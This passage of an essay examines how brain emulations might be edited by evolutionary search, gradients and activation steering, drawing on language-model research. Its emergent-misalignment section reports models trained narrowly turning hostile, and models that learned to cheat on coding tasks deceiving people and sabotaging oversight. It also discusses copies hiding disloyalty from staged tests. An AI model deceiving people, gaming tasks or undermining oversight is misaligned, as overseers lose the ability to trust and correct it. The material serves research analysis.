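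Language models seem to be closer to this easy case. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that they could adapt a trained model to a new task by adjusting surprisingly few numbers. In one case they adjusted 200, each of which set how far the whole network moved in one random direction, and reached 90 per cent of the performance of full training. This helps to explain how Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, could train models with billions of parameters using only 30 variants per round, when earlier researchers had used 10,000 or more for far smaller networks.

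A search with few variants probably works only if the network has already learned a good deal. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) reports that training a language model from scratch still takes large numbers of variants. An emulated adult would also have learned a great deal, but nobody knows how many of a brain's settings matter for a particular skill.

How the owner scores the variants also matters. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, argue that the scoring method explains much of the disagreement about how many variants a search needs. If a test marks each answer only right or wrong, two variants will often get the same total, and comparing them won't show which is better. A score that also measures how close each answer came would usually separate them. An employer who recorded only whether each emulation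 passed an exam would run many copies without learning which settings were better.

*Hyper-ES* proposes searching a much smaller set of directions, provided that some of them lead to the desired improvement. Fifty receptor strengths would be a small set, and some combination of them might make an emulation more patient, but no combination would teach it tax law.

### What has search achieved in language models?

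Qiu and colleagues tested their method mainly on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 by calculating 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The evolution strategy raised accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points across seven models, compared with about 21 for GRPO, a standard training method that uses gradients.

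On one model, Qiu's group had reported 37 per cent for the evolution strategy and 15 per cent for GRPO. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, measured 53 per cent for the evolution strategy and 56 per cent for GRPO on the same model. GRPO scored higher in seven of their eight comparisons, usually by a few points. The two groups may have set up GRPO differently. Together, the results suggest that an evolution strategy can often come close to gradient training in models of this size, but not that it is generally better.

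Abdi and colleagues also found that the models lost older abilities. After about 200 rounds, further training on Countdown hardly helped, but the model's accuracy on a test of everyday reasoning kept falling and ended about 10 per cent below its best. Accuracy on that test stayed stable with GRPO.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a model on four tasks in turn, using either an evolution strategy or GRPO. With the evolution strategy, the model's score on a general-knowledge test fell from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent, but it got better at following instructions. GRPO had the opposite effects, though the rise in score was slight. The evolution strategy moved the model's parameters 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO did. Most of that movement was a random walk through settings that barely affected the task, but some of those settings evidently mattered for something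 else. The model kept its earlier skills much better when the researchers stopped after 100 rounds per task instead of 300.

If an automated search tested an emulated accountant only on tax problems, she might get better at them while slowly losing her French, because the test wouldn't detect changes that damaged it. The owner could add French to the test, but only if they thought to do so.

Gan and Isola (2026) tried an even simpler method in *Neural Thickets*. They made up to 5,000 random variants of a language model at once, kept the 50 that did best on some practice problems, and combined their answers to each new problem by vote. This matched or beat standard training on most tasks. It failed with untrained networks and with a very small trained one. Random changes improved performance more often in larger models, but the variants tended to get better at one task and worse at others.

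Some of the gain was only in formatting. On school mathematics problems, the 50 variants together got 86.7 per cent right. Of this, 19 percentage points came from problems the original model had solved but written up in the wrong format, and 12.3 from problems it had got wrong.

The voting may explain much of the rest. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) gave each copy of a network a fixed random preference for some words over others, without changing its parameters. They then selected copies and had them vote as before. One model's accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 63.3 to 81.3 per cent, compared with 74.7 per cent for random changes to the parameters with the same number of copies. An owner of emulations could try something similar without editing any of them, by asking fifty copies in different saved states the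 same question and taking the most common answer.

Many of the winning variants are also lucky. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) ran a similar search on 18 models and kept the best 20 of 300 variants for each. On average, about a fifth of those still beat the original model on new questions, and for six of the models none did.

### Would random changes break a brain?

Language models tolerate random changes well, but brains might not. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson allows for a limited set of useful tweaks, but he doesn't say how anyone would find them or how many failures would come first. Some readers attribute a stronger view to him, that brains are too fragile for random edits and too poorly understood for well-chosen ones, so nearly every change would do harm. One reader who asked him about it recalls that he wasn't very confident that search would fail to make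 emulations much more intelligent, but didn't expect such gains to change their society dramatically.

That reader thought brains were tougher than the book implies, because people can function after severe damage, even the loss of half the brain. Dorit Kliemann and colleagues (2019) scanned six adults who had one hemisphere removed in childhood to treat epilepsy. All six functioned well, and the networks in their remaining hemisphere were organized much like those in other people.

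These patients had years to adapt, starting at an age when the brain adapts most easily. An adult emulation would have only as much time as the test allowed, and could adapt only if its model included the relevant kinds of learning. More importantly, surviving an operation is different from becoming more capable. The same reader suggested that electrical stimulation already improves some abilities, but the evidence for this is weak. Jared Horvath and colleagues (2015) pooled studies of a common form of mild stimulation through the scalp and found that a single session had no reliable effect on healthy people's thinking.

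Another participant replied that brains are robust only to problems that animals face, such as ageing and bleeding. Editors could make changes that no brain has ever undergone, and some of these could affect parts of the mind that have no protection. Small changes can alter a person's conduct. Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow (2003) described a man who developed a sexual interest in children as a tumour grew at the front of his brain. The interest disappeared when surgeons removed the tumour and returned when the tumour grew back.

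The two sides are partly talking about different sizes and patterns of change. Suppose a neuron receives input from 10,000 equally strong synapses and an editor changes the strength of each by a random amount of about 10 per cent. The increases and decreases mostly cancel, so the total input changes by only about 0.1 per cent. Multiplying every synapse's strength by 1.1 would change the total by 10 per cent. Small random edits spread over the whole brain could therefore disrupt it less than a global parameter change.

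Living brains undergo something like random edits all the time. Noam Ziv and Naama Brenner (2018) reviewed evidence that synapses grow and shrink considerably over days, even when the neurons are inactive. People keep most of their skills and memories through this, so an emulation could probably survive random edits of about the same size. But the brain may have processes that repair the effects of these fluctuations, and an emulation would need those repair processes too.

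The view attributed to Hanson is probably too pessimistic about small, scattered changes. The objection about unfamiliar disturbances is stronger for large edits and for edits that change many related parts in the same direction. Neither side has evidence that random changes to a brain would improve anything.

### What would a week-long test cost?

A language model can attempt 800 puzzles in minutes, but the owner of an emulation may have to let it run a whole project to find out whether an edit has made it better at running projects, which could take much longer.

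Suppose each test takes a week of subjective time and the owner wants to try a million variants. At 1,000 times human speed, a week passes in about ten minutes, so with enough computers to run all the variants at once, the whole experiment could be over in that time. But the variants would together have lived through a million weeks, or about 19,000 years, and the owner would have to pay for all of that running time. With a single computer of the same speed, the experiment would take about 19 calendar years.

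An evolution strategy would need far fewer tests if it worked as well as it does in language models. With 30 variants per round and 300 rounds, it would run 9,000 week-long tests, or about 172 subjective years. The rounds have to run one after another, so the search would take about 50 hours of real time even if every variant had its own computer.

The owner could reduce testing time further by rejecting poor candidates early. If all million variants took a one-hour test and only the best 1,000 went on to the full week, the total would fall from 19,000 subjective years to about 133. But an hour is too short to reveal a slow change in mood or a failure to remember yesterday's work, so this screening would favour variants that perform well at first.

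Because the tests must be long, other emulations would also have time to monitor the search. People outside would have only ten minutes to notice a round going wrong, but an unedited emulation running at the same speed would have a week. It would lose this advantage if somebody invented a much faster way to judge a mind than watching it work.

Someone would have to agree to have their emulation copied and altered many times. Most changes would probably make the brain slightly worse, and some much worse, so the volunteers would tend to be people who didn't mind creating impaired copies of themselves. An owner who wanted a cautious or compassionate emulation might find few suitable candidates.

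### Search in fly models and in patients

Tests take much less computing when the score is the activity of a single cell. Shiu and his colleagues ran such tests on their fly brain model in 2024. They switched on the neurons that sense sugar and recorded which others became active. Then they silenced the responding neurons one at a time and checked whether a motor neuron that extends the proboscis, the fly's feeding organ, still fired. They also switched on other neurons in the feeding region to see which could drive that motor neuron. When they compared the model's predictions with experiments on living flies, about nine in ten agreed.

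Sarah Pugliese and colleagues (2025) searched models of the fly's nerve cord for neurons that carry commands from the brain and, when activated, make the leg's motor neurons fire in a rhythm suitable for walking. They then pruned the network, checking that the rhythm continued, until they reached a core circuit of three cells.

Neither team had to know in advance which cells were important, so someone editing an emulation without understanding it could run the same kind of search. But these searches identified which cells contribute to a behaviour the fly already had. Neither team looked for changes that would make a fly feed or walk better than a real one.

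Doctors come closer to that in deep brain stimulation. Surgeons place electrodes in the brain, usually to treat Parkinson's disease, and a clinician then chooses which contacts on each electrode to use and the strength, length and frequency of the pulses. There are thousands of combinations, and researchers still disagree about why the treatment works. Fuyuko Sasaki and colleagues (2021) let a program choose the settings. A motion sensor measured the patient's symptoms, and the program used the result to pick the next setting. In a small trial, the program took fewer steps than a clinician to find settings that worked about as well.

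Jan Roediger and colleagues (2023) avoided most of the trial and error by using a program that predicted good settings from the electrode's position and earlier patients' results. In a trial with 35 patients, its settings controlled movement symptoms about as well as those clinicians had chosen over a much longer period.

These trials show that a program can usefully adjust a human brain even when no one can fully explain what the adjustments do. But they involve only a few settings and an illness the treatment is already known to relieve. The symptoms also respond quickly. Tremor can improve within seconds, whereas deep brain stimulation for depression may take weeks or months to help, so a program trying thirty settings could take years. Running an emulation faster than real time would shorten the search in calendar time, but the emulation would still experience just as many years.

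### Following a gradient

An evolution strategy estimates the best direction from trial runs, but a program can sometimes calculate it. The component model of a GABA-A receptor, for example, gives the rate at which the current rises as the receptor gets stronger. Other component models give a similar rate for each later step: how much the current changes the voltage, how much the voltage changes the cell's output, and how much that output affects the next cell. The program can multiply these rates backwards through the network, starting from the score, to find how much a small change in each setting would affect the score.

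This takes no knowledge of what any circuit represents. Measuring the effect of each of 100 trillion connections separately would take 100 trillion runs, but the backward calculation finds all of these effects with roughly the computation of a few runs.

Michael Deistler and colleagues (2025) built a simulator called Jaxley that automates the search for better settings in detailed models of neurons with ion channels. They used it to fit models with hundreds of parameters to recordings from cells, sometimes orders of magnitude more efficiently than with earlier methods. They also trained a network of these simulated neurons, with 100,000 parameters, to classify images.

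Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) used gradients to tune a model of the fly's visual system. They took the wiring from a map of the fly's brain and left 734 global parameters free, including each cell type's time constant and the strength of each type of connection. They trained the network to detect movement in video clips. Cells that respond to particular directions of motion in living flies came to do so in the model, although nobody had trained them to. The team trained fifty versions from different starting points and got different settings. The versions that did the task better also tended to predict the activity of real cells better.

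This is encouraging for an editor who has a good wiring map and a clear task. But the team used training to fill in missing facts about an ordinary fly, whereas an editor of an emulation would start with settings that already worked and want to improve on them.

Spikes are one of several things that make gradients harder to use in an emulated person. In a simple integrate-and-fire neuron, a small increase in input usually leaves the number of spikes unchanged, but occasionally it adds a whole spike. The gradient is therefore zero nearly everywhere and undefined at the jumps. Programmers often replace the jump with a smooth slope during the backward calculation, which gives a useful but approximate direction. Models of ion channels, like those in Jaxley, change smoothly and don't need this trick.

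Chaotic activity is probably a more serious obstacle. If a tiny difference between two runs grew tenfold every 100 milliseconds, it would grow ten-billion-fold in a second. The gradient would be correct but almost useless, because it would describe only changes too small to matter. Luke Metz and colleagues (2021) showed that gradients fail this way in several kinds of simulation, and that methods based on random trials can do better. One such method, an evolution strategy, averages over changes of a realistic size, so it can sometimes find a trend where the exact gradient shows only noise.

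The time span is a problem even without chaos. To calculate backwards through a week of an emulation's life, the program needs the state of every neuron at every moment. With 86 billion neurons, steps of one millisecond and a single four-byte number for each neuron, a week would take about 200 exabytes, or 200 million terabytes. The program could save only occasional states and recompute the rest, but it would take longer to run. The 200 exabytes also don't include the synapses, which change too in an emulation that learns.

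The editor also has to choose a score with a formula, so that the program can calculate how changes in the emulation's output would affect it. The score could compare the emulation's words with an expert's answer, but there is no formula for how a customer decides to complain. GRPO and similar methods avoid the need for such a formula by trying several answers and making the better ones more likely. They still require calculating how each setting affects the chance of a particular answer, which brings back the problems of spikes and chaos.

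If a search is scored only on how well it matches recordings of a brain, many different settings may score well. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that recordings of ordinary activity often don't determine a model's parameters uniquely. A program could find settings that reproduce everything in the recordings but change how the person behaves in a situation the recordings didn't cover.

### How much carries over to a copied brain?

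Nobody has applied an evolution strategy or a gradient to an emulation of a person, so most of the optimism comes from artificial networks. Gan and Isola's smallest experiment suggests which differences between the two might matter. They trained simple networks to continue curves, then made 1,000 random variants of each and tested how well the variants continued a straight line. Random changes hardly affected an untrained network. Variants of a network that had learned many kinds of curve continued the line in many different ways, and some fitted it well. A network that had learned only straight lines already continued them almost perfectly, which left almost no room for improvement.

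Like the second network, a person has learned many kinds of things. But an employer would probably scan an expert, such as a surgeon, and want her to get even better at her specialty, which is closer to the third network's case. Random changes might improve her surgery less than a skill she hasn't mastered, such as chess.

There are also fewer easy gains to find in a person than in a language model. A language model has learned to imitate millions of writers, so it may be able to produce the right answer but give it in a form that the test rejects. A person who has read the instructions will usually get the form right. If much of the improvement that search produces in language models comes from fixing such mistakes, the same search would improve an emulation less.

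Chaotic activity would make the scores noisier too, because even a tiny edit could lead two copies into different trains of thought. In the formula that Dailey and colleagues derive, when accidental variation in the scores quadruples, the best size for the random changes doubles. The average variant then falls four times as far below its parent. The owner could give longer tests instead, but they would take more subjective time.

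The number of connections matters less by itself if few of them affect the score. With 30 variants and 100 trillion independent settings, each unit of useful movement would come with nearly two million units of irrelevant movement, compared with 15,000 in the language model. An emulation might tolerate this for a few rounds and then begin to lose memories.

These difficulties are a reason to start with a few dozen global parameters. The irrelevant movement would be small, and a search could finish within a few thousand tests. Searching the synapses directly could produce much larger changes, but its success depends on properties of the brain that no one has measured.

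Researchers could now begin to measure how fragile a copied brain is. Shiu's model takes its wiring from a real fly rather than from training on a task, so they could add random errors to its synapse counts and see how large the errors have to be before feeding and grooming fail. Finding out whether random changes could improve a copied brain would require a model that learns, and enough behaviour to score.

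## How would anyone know that an edit was safe?

An owner whose search has produced a higher-scoring accountant must decide whether to make a million copies of her. If nobody understands what the edit changed, the owner can judge it only by her behaviour. Suppose she now stays calm when a client shouts at her. She may be less easily frightened, have stopped caring what clients think, or no longer notice that people are angry. The conversation could sound the same in each case. The difference might appear only when a client has good reason to be angry, and the owner would have to think of testing that situation.

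Engineers can calculate how a bridge will respond to a load it has never carried, because they know what holds it up. The makers of an opaque emulation know how its parts behave, which is like knowing the strength of the steel, but they have to run the whole person in a new situation to find out what she will do. Drug-like edits, selection and search all have this limit because each relies on testing behaviour.

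### Which failures would tests miss?

Testing an edit on a few copies is enough to reveal whether it causes seizures or confusion within minutes. Other failures take much longer to appear. Antipsychotic drugs can cause tardive dyskinesia, uncontrollable movements that often affect the face and tongue, usually after months or years of treatment. A fast emulation could run through two simulated years in less than a day, but the editor would have to guess how long to wait.

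Some failures are also rare. American regulators approved natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, in November 2004. Its makers suspended sales three months later because patients had developed a dangerous brain infection. Tarek Yousry and colleagues (2006) reviewed more than 3,000 people who had taken the drug in trials and put the risk of infection at about 1 in 1,000 over an average of 18 months. A trial with a few hundred patients would probably have found no cases.

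A change of motive can go unnoticed even when it is common. Doctors treat Parkinson's disease with drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors, and they judge the treatment mainly by how well the patient moves. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010) assessed 3,090 patients and found compulsive gambling, buying, eating or sexual behaviour in 17 per cent of those taking such drugs and 7 per cent of the others. A test of movement would have counted many of the patients with compulsions as successes. The survey can't prove that the drugs caused the compulsions, but doctors have often seen them fade when patients stop taking the drugs.

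An edited accountant who had become less honest might likewise file accurate accounts until she had a chance to steal. She might also hide the change, especially if she knew that the owner deleted disloyal copies. Shulman suggests putting copies through staged situations to learn whom they are loyal to. An owner could stage an opportunity to steal much more convincingly in a virtual office than in a real one, but copies who knew about this practice might suspect that every such opportunity was a test.

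### What does an unedited twin add?

An unedited copy of the emulation is a nearly perfect control for the edited one until the two diverge, because they start out identical except for the edit. In a drug trial, the people who take the drug differ from those who take the placebo in their genes, their childhoods and how they slept the night before, so researchers need large groups to average out these differences.

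The usual formula for the number of copies needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/d)²

Here d is the smallest difference the editor wants to detect, and s is the standard deviation of scores within each group. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent when the edit does nothing, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of size d.

Suppose the editor wants to detect a change of 0.1 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 54th. With groups of unrelated people, s is 1 and the formula gives about 1,600 people per group. If using copies of one person halves s, the number falls to about 400. The reduction could be much larger on a short test in a quiet virtual room, where copies have little time to diverge, and smaller over a year of ordinary life.

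An 80 per cent chance of detection means the editor would miss one such change in five. Cutting this to one in a hundred would take about 920 copies per group instead of 400. The editor also has to watch for side effects on many traits. Even if an edit did nothing, a comparison of 200 traits would produce about ten false alarms. The editor could test those ten again on fresh copies to see which differences persisted, whereas doctors who find an unexpected side effect usually have to recruit new patients.

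### What do 3,000 trials without a failure prove?

If an edit has a probability p of causing a failure in each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the failure rate p is 0.001, the chance of seeing no failures in n = 3,000 trials is about 5 per cent. So an editor who gets that result can't confidently rule out a failure rate of 0.1 per cent. In general, after n trials without a failure, the highest failure rate that remains plausible is about 3/n.

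If each trial is one working day and the owner then runs a million copies, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent would mean 1,000 failures a day. To show with the same confidence that there would be at most about one failure a day, the editor would need three million trial days without a failure, or more than 8,000 subjective years.

The trials also have to be independent and resemble the life the copies will lead. Suppose the edit makes the accountant panic whenever she hears a fire alarm. If the editor runs 3,000 copies through office days without an alarm, all of them will pass. The calculation gives an upper bound on her failure rate only for days like the ones in the test.

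Testing copies of one person also reveals little about anyone else. Suppose that an edit harms one person in ten because of some peculiarity of their brain. If the editor tests it only on copies of someone it doesn't harm, even 3,000 copies won't reveal the problem. The editor would need to test 29 different people to have a 95 per cent chance of including somebody whom the edit harms. A hundred copies each of thirty people would therefore be much better evidence about people in general than 3,000 copies of one.

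An owner who planned to use only copies of that one person could reasonably test only her. But if the tests missed a weakness, every copy would have it. If a fire alarm triggered that weakness, broadcasting one to all million offices could stop the whole business at once.

### When the test becomes the target

Testing is harder when the owner has already used the scores to choose the variant. By Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. This can happen in a search even if no one tries to cheat.

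Suppose an owner scores an emulated auditor by how many accounts she closes in a day. Each closed account is worth £100 to the client, but each error she misses costs £2,000.

| Variant | Accounts closed per day | Errors missed | Daily value to the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 1 per 100 accounts | £1,600 |
| Reads faster | 22 | 1 per 100 accounts | £1,760 |
| No longer checks her work | 30 | 1 per 10 accounts | −£3,000 |

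Suppose also that one random edit in 20 makes her read faster and one in 2,000 makes her stop checking. Among 20 variants, the owner has a 64 per cent chance of finding a faster reader and only about a 1 per cent chance of finding one who doesn't check. Among 10,000, at least one will almost certainly have stopped checking, and she will get the top score, so the larger search produces a worse auditor.

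The owner could plant errors in the test accounts and subtract points for missing them. The search could still pick a variant who had lost something the new score left out, such as courtesy to clients. A second exam that the search never used would expose a winner who had been lucky or had learned a trick that worked only on the first, but it wouldn't help with anything both exams ignored.

### Narrow training with broad effects

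In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a language model on one task changed its behaviour on many others. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw but didn't mention it. When they then asked it a selected set of questions on other subjects, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did. The trained model praised Nazis, for example, and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment".

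Quanta Magazine (2025) points out that the training data was tiny compared with the text the model had originally learned from. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that experts surveyed beforehand by Betley's group had not expected the result. The purpose of the code seemed to matter too. When the users in the examples said they wanted insecure code for teaching, the trained model behaved normally on the original tests.

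The effect also appears when a model receives only scores, which is closer to what an owner would do in a search. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, rewarded a model for giving inaccurate answers about one subject, such as health or car maintenance. For many of these subjects, the training made the model misaligned more generally. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks deceived people and sabotaged oversight more often, though they did not become broadly malicious.

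How often this happens is less certain. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the result with GPT-4o but found it "far from universal" among 12 open models. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, got misalignment rates between 3.7 and 12.9 per cent from the same set of answers by changing the marking rules and the model that did the marking. They also trained a model on harmless but unpopular artistic tastes, and 5.9 per cent of its coherent answers counted as misaligned.

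An emulation's editor should therefore include a third group of copies that receive a harmless edit of about the same size. If those copies become hostile too, the cause may be the disturbance to the brain rather than the specific edit being tested.

#### Why did the training spread?

Wang and colleagues compared activity inside GPT-4o before and after training and found that one pattern, which they called a "toxic persona", had become more active. Adding this pattern to the original model caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the trained models made them behave better. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) likewise argues that the training draws on characters the model could already represent. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), researchers trained models separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous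 sports. Three of the five parts of the network they ranked most important were the same each time.

There may be other causes. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) suggests that training a model to contradict its own beliefs can make it misaligned. The form of the training material also matters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), human-written documents about villains did not reliably cause misalignment, but model-generated questions and answers based on them did.

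#### Did the remedies work?

Wang and colleagues reported that training on 200 good examples removed the misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, used up to 10,000. Their models did well on the standard questions but could still give misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the original coding task.

The same group trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were for fish dishes containing poison, while the rest were safe and contained no fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer when a user complained of being bored on a road trip, but it did so 8.7 per cent of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples contained insecure code. Fewer than 0.4 per cent of the model's ordinary answers were misaligned, compared with 22.3 per cent when it had to write its answers as code.

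Another remedy is to tell the model during training that it is playing a malicious assistant, and to leave out this instruction afterwards. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that this greatly reduces misalignment in ordinary use. But Dubiński and colleagues found that the instruction could later trigger bad behaviour, as could harmless instructions with a similar form. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a related method that prepares the model at an earlier stage of training lowered misalignment outside the training subject from 41 to 17 per cent.

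#### Would the same happen in a brain?

The percentages probably don't carry over to an emulation. A little training may be enough to change which kind of writer a language model imitates, but a person's character forms over decades, and programmers who write insecure code don't usually start praising Nazis. Most edits to an emulation would also be quite unlike training on bad answers.

The results are more useful as a warning about tests. In any network where one part contributes to many behaviours, an edit meant to change one behaviour may change others. The Parkinson's drugs are better evidence that this can happen to a person's motives. The fish recipes also suggest that if a search trained an accountant in one virtual office, the editor should test her there as well as in interviews elsewhere, because the old surroundings might bring out behaviour that the interviews would miss.

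### What happens to the variants that fail?

Whether owners could acceptably delete the many impaired or mentally ill variants that Shulman expects depends partly on whether those variants can suffer.

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes judging emulated animals by analogy with real ones. Since nobody can yet tell whether software suffers, he would "assume that any emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original", as BioEdge quotes him. In a passage quoted in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he argues that if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching an emulated mouse's simulated tail. He suggests giving virtual mice virtual painkillers, according to Gizmodo. If an edit were tested by comparing an edited copy with its unedited twin, both would need the same painkiller, and the result might not hold without it.

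Sandberg sees a harder problem with people. He argues that if it would be wrong to let a biological patient in some condition die, it would be wrong to switch off an emulation in the same condition. MercatorNet quotes his warning that this could leave "a large number of emulation 'patients'" to look after. An owner could instead pause them, which would at least stop any suffering, or in some cases reverse the edit.

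Deletion probably becomes harder to justify the longer a variant has lived. After ten minutes it has few memories that its unedited twin lacks, but after two years it may have friends and plans of its own. The long tests needed to reveal delayed failures would therefore also create the variants that have the most to lose from deletion.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine how much suffering a trial-and-error project might involve. Their fictional emulation, Emma, starts from averaged scans of thousands of brains and barely functions. Her makers adjust her for the equivalent of several million years before her mind resembles a dreaming or psychotic person's, and for about another million before she thinks coherently. An editor who started with a working copy of one person should do far better. Bradley and Saad use Emma to identify wrongs that developers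 could easily commit, not to forecast what will happen. These wrongs include systematic deception, which a staged test of loyalty requires. They conclude that people should delay creating such minds until these problems are resolved.

#### Could somebody monitor them for suffering?

Philosophers have proposed a way to infer what some digital minds feel. They imagine surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. If the person's experience of red changed to green along the way, he would still insist that nothing had changed, because the chips would produce the same behaviour. The philosophers find it implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about his own experience, so they conclude that the resulting digital brain probably has the same experiences as the original person.

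Under their proposal, developers would create an advanced digital mind only if a series of small steps like this could connect it to a normally functioning human. They would then monitor it for the states that accompany suffering in people and prevent it from entering those states. This could work for a faithful copy and perhaps for mild edits. But the proposal does not count people who are mentally ill or on drugs as normally functioning, so a badly damaged variant might have no suitable human counterpart. The rule would forbid creating such a variant, yet an editor who doesn't understand the emulation often couldn't know that an edit would produce one until after running the edited version. Developers would also need to recognize suffering in the emulated brain's activity, which takes some understanding of what that activity means.

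#### How many trials would consent and welfare rules allow?

A volunteer could agree before the scan to let experimenters edit her copies, and every copy would remember agreeing. But an edit might change what a copy wants or leave it unable to understand the agreement. If the edit made the copy more obedient, its continued consent would mean very little.

A fair rule would probably let any copy withdraw from testing. Withdrawals would reduce the number of trials and could also bias the results. If the 40 most distressed of 400 edited copies left, the remaining 360 would make the edit look safer than it was. The editor would therefore have to count each withdrawal as a possible failure.

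Emulation research could be regulated like animal research. *The Interests of Digital Minds* notes that the United Kingdom requires a licence for every project that experiments on living vertebrates. Suppose a similar licence for emulations let a project make at most ten variants seriously ill, and one in ten new variants became that ill. The project would have to stop after about 100 variants. An evolution strategy with 30 variants per round would complete only three rounds, whereas the language models in the last section often trained for hundreds. A search of 300 rounds would create 9,000 variants and make about 900 people seriously ill.

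The same limit would interfere much less with testing an edit that was already fairly safe. If the edit made one copy in 1,000 seriously ill, 3,000 trials would produce about three such cases. So welfare rules of this kind would mainly restrict the search for new edits. Researchers could still test promising edits, provided they could find them in so few attempts.

*Sims and Vulnerability* argues that protecting emulations depends mainly on well-designed institutions, and that several competing institutions would protect them better than one central authority. But competition could also weaken protection. Shulman warns that if an edit raises productivity but also the risk of insanity or changed values, competitive pressure could force owners to adopt it. If owners could choose their regulator, they would have a reason to pick one that allowed more failed variants. Competition would be more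 likely to protect emulations if they could choose the regulator themselves, but a copy that its owner can pause or delete at any moment has little power to choose.

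## How much more could be edited if parts of the emulation were understood?

An owner who could recognize distress in an emulation's activity could stop a bad trial early and might be able to relieve the distress directly. This would require some understanding of what the activity means, but far less than a full account of the brain.

Such understanding comes in degrees. Suppose the accountant is afraid of dogs. An editor might know only that a pattern of activity appears whenever she sees one, which is enough to detect the fear. If the editor also finds that producing the pattern frightens her when no dog is there, suppressing the pattern might calm her for a while. To remove the fear permanently without making her less cautious in traffic, the editor would probably have to know which synapses store what she learned when a dog bit her.

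Artificial neural networks are the best available test of how much partial understanding would help an editor. Researchers have complete access to a language model, as an editor would to an emulation, and they know how its parts behave because engineers designed them. Yet nobody can fully explain how a large model arrives at its answers.

### Steering with a difference of averages

Suppose a researcher wants a language model to give more cautious advice. The model works through a series of layers, and each layer's activity is a list of several thousand numbers. The most common method, called steering, has four steps.

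1. The researcher writes pairs of prompts, one asking for a cautious answer and the other for a reckless one.
2. The model runs on all of them while a program records the activity at one layer.
3. The program averages the cautious recordings, averages the reckless ones and subtracts the second average from the first. The result is the steering vector, v.
4. In later runs, the program adds a multiple of v to the layer's ordinary activity h:

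h′ = h + αv

α sets the strength of the steering. If each layer had only three numbers, the averages might be (5, 2, 1) for cautious answers and (3, 2, 4) for reckless ones, so their difference, v, is (2, 0, −3). If the current activity is (4, 1, 3) and α is 0.5, steering changes it to (5, 1, 1.5).

The researcher has to know which recordings were cautious, but not what the numbers represent or how the model produces advice. An editor could therefore try the same method on the accountant. Copies started from one saved state would go through calm and stressful meetings while a program recorded how fast each neuron fired. The editor would then feed extra current to the neurons that fired faster in calm meetings and inhibit those that fired faster in stressful ones.

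Starting from one saved state would remove differences such as tiredness. But if every calm meeting was with the same client, the vector would also encode that client's face. Average firing rates also leave out spike timing, which may matter for some kinds of thought.

### Persona vectors

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues automated the method for character traits and called the results persona vectors. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), their procedure needs only a plain-language description of the trait. A second AI model uses this description to write the contrasting instructions and the test questions. Chen's group concentrated on malice, flattery and making up facts. Adding a vector made the model show more of the trait, and subtracting it afterwards reduced the trait, though strong subtraction also lowered scores on a general-knowledge test.

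The vectors also helped to predict how malicious or flattering a reply would be, using activity recorded just before the model began it. When further training changed the model's character, as in the experiments on emergent misalignment, its activity moved along the matching vector. An editor could check in the same way whether a search for faster accountants was also making them more callous.

Traits can also be combined to some extent. *PERSONA* (2026) steered a model with vectors based on the Big Five, a standard set of personality dimensions, and then gave it a personality questionnaire. Adding the vectors for "outgoing" and "compassionate" raised its scores for extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting "compassionate" from "outgoing" kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness. Most scores rose steadily with steering strength, although "dependable" was an exception. A questionnaire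 records how the model describes itself, which may differ from how it behaves.

Sometimes a vector made for one purpose works for another. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) used vectors for general roles, such as a skeptic or a judge, to make two models less inclined to agree with whatever the user said. The best role vectors reduced this tendency 68 per cent as much as a purpose-made vector in one model and 98 per cent as much in the other. The researchers did not test whether the models kept their general abilities. An editor might similarly record the accountant's brain state while she checks a suspicious invoice and add some of it when she deals with a persuasive salesman.

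A language model will take on almost any character on request, so researchers can collect as many examples of a trait as they like. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) extended the approach to 19 general traits. The accountant could pretend to be dishonest, but the recordings would show her brain pretending. Her character is probably also harder to shift than a model's. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes the usual persona of language models as "somewhat fragile", because some ordinary conversations can move a model away from it. Steering an emulation may therefore work better on states that the person really enters, such as calm or suspicion, than on traits she has never had.

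### How reliable is steering?

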